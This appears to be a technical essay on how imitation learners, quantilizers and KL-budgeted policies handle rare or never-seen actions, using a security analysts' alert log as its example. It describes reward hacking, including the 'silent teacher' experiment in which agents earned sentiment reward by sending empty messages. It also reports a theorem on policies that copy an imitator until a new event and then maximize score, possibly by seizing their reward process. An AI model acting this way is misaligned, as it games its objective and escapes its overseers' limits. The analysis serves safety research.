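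Experienced analysts could also review a sample of the imitator's new actions and mark those that nobody in the job would take. This uses knowledge that isn't in the counts. In a sample of 300 new actions from imitator B, about 200 would be never-taken, and reviewers would probably notice many of them. They would find it harder to tell an action that analysts take once in 50,000 alerts from one they never take. Even if the reviewers were always right and accepted all 300 actions, by the rule of three up to 1% of the unseen mass could still be on never-taken actions. For an imitator with an unseen mass of 3%, that is about one alert in 3,300.

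## What happens when an optimizer draws on the unseen mass

An imitator that takes a never-taken action once in 3,300 alerts may be tolerable on its own. A quantilizer that picks from the best-scoring 1% of the imitator's probability can make any action up to 100 times as likely, so it could take such actions as often as once in 33 alerts. The accuracy an imitator needs therefore depends on how strongly another process selects from its outputs.

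### How far a quantilizer can amplify rare actions

A q-quantilizer gives unseen actions a total probability of at most g(U)/q. If the imitator matches the analysts' 3% exactly, this bound is 300% at q = 1%, so it doesn't constrain the quantilizer. If unseen actions score best, they fill the whole top 1%, and the quantilizer takes only unseen actions even though the imitator passed the check. With a perfect imitator, these would all be actions that analysts occasionally take, but imitator B from the previous section puts 2% of its probability on actions that no analyst ever takes, and those could fill the top 1% by themselves.

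That is the worst case. If the score were unrelated to novelty, unseen actions would still make up 3% of the choices. If an unseen action were ten times as likely as a recorded one to score in the top 1%, unseen actions would make up about 24% of the choices. Flawed scores can easily favour novelty. For example, switching off the alerting system gets the best score for a reason that analysts would reject, so it isn't in the log.

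The table also includes a class of harmful actions, such as deleting the login records, to which the imitator assigns a probability of one in a million.

| q | Limit on unseen actions | Limit on the harmful class | Chance of at least one harmful case in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitator alone) | 3% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 10% | 30% | 0.001% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% | 0.01% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | over 99.99% |

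By the rule of three, the team would need about 3 million human responses with none of these harmful actions to show that analysts take them less often than the imitator does. The estimate of the total unseen mass is too imprecise to replace that test, since its margin of error, 0.45 percentage points, is 4,500 times the probability of this class of actions.

A team can also start from the risk it will accept. If it wants at most a 1% chance of a harmful case in 10,000 decisions, it can allow about one case per million decisions. At q = 1%, the base distribution may then contain at most one harmful case per 100 million responses. To show that even the analysts are that safe, the team would need 300 million responses without a harmful case, the equivalent of 30,000 logs the size of this one.

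Sampling several candidates and keeping the best has a similar effect. If unseen actions always score highest, the best of 100 candidates is a recorded action only when all 100 are recorded actions, which happens about 5% of the time.

The cap on harmful actions also limits useful ones. The essay *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve a Sudoku puzzle but not the way a human would. Its imitation of a human solver usually fails, so a quantilizer built on that imitation will probably fail too unless q is very low. If the imitation succeeds once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer succeeds at most once in 10,000.

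### What a KL budget allows

Developers of language models often use a different limit. They start with an imitator and apply reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, while restricting how far the new policy may diverge from the imitator. Writing π for the policy, the divergence is

D(π ‖ g) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / g(a) ).

A KL budget caps this divergence. The order of the two distributions matters. Training penalizes the imitator for missing what people do, whereas this divergence penalizes the policy for doing what the imitator rarely does.

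Consider a policy that moves entirely onto a set of actions S. The cheapest way is to keep the imitator's proportions within S and multiply every probability there by 1/g(S). The logarithm in the formula is then the same for every action in S, so the divergence is

ln( 1 / g(S) ).

For the unseen set, with g(U) = 3%, this is about 3.5 nats. A larger budget reaches rarer sets:

| KL budget | Rarest set the policy can move onto entirely | Human observations without a case needed to test a set that rare |
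|---|---|---|
| 3.5 nats | 1 in 33 | 100 |
| 5 nats | 1 in 148 | 450 |
| 10 nats | 1 in 22,026 | 66,000 |
| 13.8 nats | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 20 nats | 1 in 485 million | 1.5 billion |

We can use a log of 10,000 responses to test a class of actions named in advance only if the class has a probability of at least about 1 in 3,300, or 8.1 nats. With a budget larger than 8.1 nats, the policy can move onto actions so rare that we can't tell from the log whether the imitator overestimates them.

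A KL budget also gives much weaker protection against rare actions than a quantilizer does. A 0.01-quantilizer diverges from its base by at most 4.6 nats and gives the one-in-a-million class at most 0.01%. A policy with a budget of 4.6 nats can give the same class up to 38%. This is because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the amplification over everything the policy does, so a policy can make one action far more likely and still stay within the budget by staying close to the imitator the rest of the time. With a budget of 10 nats, a class is guaranteed to stay below 1% only if the imitator gives it a probability below about one in 10^436, which no amount of sampling could confirm.

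Many developers subtract a penalty from the score instead of setting a fixed budget. The penalty is the divergence multiplied by a coefficient β. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models, derives the optimal policy under this rule. The policy multiplies each output's probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. At β = 0.1, an output that scores one point more than another therefore gains a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, relative to it.

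A policy can be close to the imitator but far from the human demonstrators, even when the imitator is close to them. Cohen and colleagues prove this with two actions, one of which the demonstrators never take. If the imitator takes that action 1% of the time and the policy copies the imitator exactly, the policy's divergence from the imitator is zero and the demonstrators' divergence from the imitator is about 0.01 nats. But the policy's divergence from the demonstrators is infinite.

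A cap on total variation distance would be worse than a KL budget. Cohen and colleagues show that the best policy under such a cap raises the probability only of actions that maximize the expected score. With a cap of 5 percentage points, the policy could switch off the alerting system 5% of the time, even if the imitator were perfect and gave that action zero probability, whereas a finite KL budget would rule that action out.

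### Why a careful imitator credits actions that nobody takes

Cohen and colleagues argue that better training would not remove all of the weight an imitator puts on actions that were never taken. Their main theorem shows where this weight comes from and how a policy can exploit it.

Their imitator gives every computer program that could describe how the demonstrators behave a starting weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs start with more weight. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule and predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This method, called Solomonoff induction, is a formal ideal of open-minded prediction that no computer can carry out exactly.

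For any program that predicts the analysts well, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, such as the first alert from a new data centre, and from then on chooses whatever actions maximize the score. Both programs give the same probability to the responses recorded before the event, so no amount of that data can change the ratio between their weights.

The second program needs extra code to recognize the event, calculate the score and search for a policy that reaches a target value. If this code takes Δ bits, the program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Every program has such a variant, so when the event happens, the variants together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives the score-maximizing behaviour at least that much probability. A policy that adopts this behaviour diverges from the imitator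 by at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, in total from then on.

The policy can copy the imitator, which uses none of its budget for deviating from it, until something simple and unprecedented happens. It can then use the whole budget.

The bound has no term for what the demonstrators would really do after the event or for the amount of training data. More data help only by using up the simple events, so that the next new one takes more code to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It grows this slowly because merely reaching a certain time step counts as a new event, and some very distant time steps take only a few bits to describe.

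The theorem shows that a budget just small enough to prevent near-maximal scores can barely grow as the data accumulate. This is a safety problem only if near-maximal scores are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues argue that they often are, for example when an agent could permanently secure a high reward by taking control of the process that assigns it. The theorem doesn't show that a small budget is unsafe. If the extra code took 100 bits, about as much as 13 characters of text, the bound would be 69 nats.

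### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether a real language model allows such behaviour. They used Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, to continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. A second network adjusted the model's predictions for the teacher's lines. It was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, which another model scored from 0 to 1.

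Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the network's design kept the teacher's total divergence from Mixtral within a budget. The researchers trained three agents with a 20-nat budget and four with a 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student's replies were empty too. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the same conversation. With 10 nats, it partly succeeded in making the same changes.

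Most of the surprisal came from the first few empty replies. A language model predicts each line from the ones before it, so once the teacher has been silent a few times, the model gives more silence a high probability, and each further empty reply adds almost no surprisal. If the model treated every line separately and gave each empty reply a probability of 1%, 100 of them would total about 460 nats.

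For this reason, the total divergence of a conversation is more informative than the average per token. Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations while keeping the total budget the same, which halved the average budget per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and chose unmodified Mixtral over the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 84.7%. It also rated Mixtral more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat teacher in 96% of cases.

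The link to human behaviour rests on an informal estimate. Since e^10 is about 22,026, Cohen and colleagues ask whether even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They find even that rate implausibly high, and infer that the agent is more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the data, even though it stays within 10 nats of the model. Nobody counted such conversations, and a proper test would need about 66,000 comparable human conversations with no such case. The estimate also fits a teacher that always falls silent better than it fits the 10-nat teacher, which did so only some of the time.

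The failure was mild, since at worst the teacher seemed condescending. It came from one task and a model that was already modest by 2024 standards. Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian learner, and the experiment didn't test the claim that near-optimal policies tend to be simple. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward. The experiment does show that a small budget can push a conversation into a pattern people would rarely produce.

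Training practice has changed since then. When Cohen and colleagues published the paper at a conference in July 2025, they still wrote in the abstract that all leading language models were subject to a KL penalty. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 and of the Kimi models from K2 to K3 do not use one. Lambert and colleagues also left the penalty out of their training recipe for agents that use a computer terminal, after finding that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

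Lambert gives two reasons why training without a penalty for diverging from the imitator may be less risky than it sounds. Automatically checkable rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests, are harder to exploit than learned scores. Reinforcement learning also tends to find solutions close to the starting model anyway. But without the penalty, training has no explicit limit on total divergence from the imitator, so a team would have to measure that divergence afterwards.

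### Barring unseen actions

The most direct precaution is to set the probability of every unseen action to zero before the optimizer starts. Neither a quantilizer nor a policy with a finite KL budget can then take one. However, the Good-Turing estimate implies that this rule would also forbid 3% of analysts' next responses.

That average may understate the loss. New responses may be most useful when something new has happened, and a rule that forbids the hotel call also forbids the right answer to an unfamiliar attack. The loss is greater for plans with many steps, and by the earlier estimate, reducing it to 0.1% per response would take a log of about 7 million responses. Barring new responses also fails to stop a harmful action if the grouping rule puts it in the same type as a recorded one.

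A team could instead use a classifier that tries to block only dangerous actions. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) calls it safety hacking when a selected output passes a learned safety check but is unsafe. If a classifier missed 1% of imitator B's never-taken actions, actions with 0.02% of the imitator's probability would get through. A 0.01-quantilizer could raise that to about 2%.

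Another option is to lower the score of unfamiliar actions. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-N sampling with a method based on random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the outputs of a second, fixed network. The first network's predictions are worse on unfamiliar inputs, so a large error indicates that a response is unlike the training data. The paper proves, in a simplified model of language and rewards, that this penalty improves on ordinary best-of-N sampling.

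### Deferring to a human

The system can hand an alert to an analyst instead of rejecting the unseen action. An imitator with an unseen mass of 3% would hand over about 300 of every 10,000 alerts. A 0.01-quantilizer might hand over every alert, because the actions it selects from could all be unseen. The Good-Turing estimate therefore predicts the analysts' workload only when no optimizer selects among the imitator's outputs.

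Deferring also doesn't fully restore rare human behaviour. If the alerts that reach the analyst are typical, only 3% of the analyst's responses will be new. New responses then make up 0.09% of all responses, compared with 3% when analysts handle everything. The loss is smaller if the system defers mainly on alerts that call for an unusual response.

Most theoretical work on deferring is about unfamiliar situations, not unfamiliar actions. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do when mistakes may be irreversible. They prove that, in general, any method either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a family that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, both the rate of questions and the agent's shortfall can approach zero.

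*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn high rewards. The agent asks a mentor for help when a situation is too different from all earlier ones, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar situations. Its performance approaches the mentor's, and it asks less often over time.

The guarantee requires a measure of distance between situations, under which nearby situations call for similar actions, and it weakens quickly as situations become more complex. For situations with n dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall after T decisions grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, the bound after a million decisions averages about 0.03 per decision in one dimension and 0.53 in ten.

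### The pessimistic imitator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator defers, asking the demonstrator to choose.

Here is how this could work with three plausible models of the analysts:

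| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the alerting system | 0% | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lock the account | 5% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Close the alert | 70% | 69% | 71% | 69% |
| Escalate | 25% | 26% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Ask an analyst | | | | 4.1% |

If any of the three models is exactly right, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the analysts do, so it gives zero probability to actions they never take. A quantilizer that uses these probabilities as its base then takes each action at most 1/q times as often as the analysts do. Cohen and colleagues, who propose this pessimistic imitator as the answer to their negative result, prove that any policy within a KL budget of b nats from the imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator.

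The imitator ranks all models by their current weight and counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. A smaller α makes the imitator safer, but it also makes the imitator ask more questions because more models have to agree.

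Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. There were 531,441 possible models of the agent, and α was 10^(−14). In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation in three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help in about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

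The theory guarantees much less. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum over all time of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite, so questions must become rare. If all the travel agent models start with equal weight, the proven upper bound on this sum is about 2 × 10^50. In the simulation, the sum could not have exceeded 32,768 even if the imitator had asked at every step, so the bound places no limit on how often it could ask there.

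The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be among the models, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge is often unrealistic. Setting α requires an estimate of the true model's starting weight, and they have no general way to get one. Nobody knows how to approximate the method efficiently for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models could stand in for the plausible set, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

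Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a related, efficient method that works with existing models. Suppose s out of k models are safe, but nobody knows which. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to that output, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R rejections, it gives no answer.

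For any set of harmful outputs, the algorithm's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. When s = 1 and R = 1, for the three models in the table, the algorithm gives every action the same probability as the pessimistic imitator and abstains 4.1% of the time. Raising R to 2 reduces abstention to about 0.2% but doubles the bound on risk.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir warn that even harmless language models may assign such different probabilities to long outputs that abstention becomes frequent. For unseen actions, misleading agreement between models is the bigger problem. Three imitators trained on the same log could all extrapolate from muting one faulty rule to switching off the whole system, and their agreement would not be evidence that analysts ever do this.

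Staying close to human behaviour also limits what an AI can achieve. One commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the plan in Cohen and colleagues' paper works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another argued that it is often easier to recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, than to recognize every step towards it as something a person might do. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this objection, and expect their approach to allow decently superhuman performance, but not the best possible.

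### Measuring listed dangers in the imitator

A team can sample the imitator to estimate how likely it is to take any dangerous action the team can name. This doesn't require a human log, because the optimizer amplifies the imitator's probability, whatever the human rate is. If 3 million sampled outputs contain no instance of the action, the rule of three puts the imitator's probability at one in a million or less, with 95% confidence. A 0.01-quantilizer would then take the action at most once in 10,000 decisions on average. Collecting 3 million outputs is far easier than collecting 3 million human responses, but the result applies only to the situations and settings tested.

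Estimating a rare probability takes more samples than bounding it, because the sample must contain several cases of the event. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) put the requirement at about a million samples for an event with a probability of one in 100,000. Their method pauses the model as it writes, groups the unfinished outputs by how likely they seem to lead to the event, and continues more of the likelier ones. Each output has a weight that corrects for this selection, so the estimate is right on average however the researchers form the groups.

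In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead sample from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful outputs more often. They weight each harmful output by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with just 500 samples.

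Their results also show that a single answer reveals little about how a model can behave. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without using tricks to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a team has to test many versions of each situation.

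The upper limit from plain sampling is still needed alongside the faster methods. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that estimates can collapse if the altered model rarely produces some of the harmful outputs that the original model can. A team might then find none of those outputs and conclude that the risk is much lower than it is. Plain sampling avoids this problem because it draws from the distribution the team wants to measure.

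### When the demonstrations are unsafe

Some people think this attention to rare actions is misplaced. One commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* expected the statistical trade-off between safety and selection to be fairly unimportant compared with the danger that the training data are unsafe. On this view, a quantilizer is useful when the demonstrations are safe and the task needs little selection, and otherwise a better estimate of the tail won't make it useful.

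This objection applies strongly to the alert log. Suppose that 30 of the 300 singletons are harmful mistakes by analysts. These response types have a total probability of about 0.22% by the Good-Turing estimate. A 0.01-quantilizer over a perfect imitator could take them 22% of the time, which is 2,200 times the limit for the one-in-a-million class. Barring unseen actions would not help, because these actions are in the log. The pessimistic imitator would not reliably prevent them either, since it is only guaranteed not to take them more often than the analysts do.

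Harmful actions are easier to find in the log than in the unseen mass. A reviewer can read through 620 action types and mark the harmful ones, but nobody can list every action the log lacks. If the team deletes a harmful type from the log and retrains the imitator, that type becomes part of the unseen mass, and the new imitator may still give it some probability.
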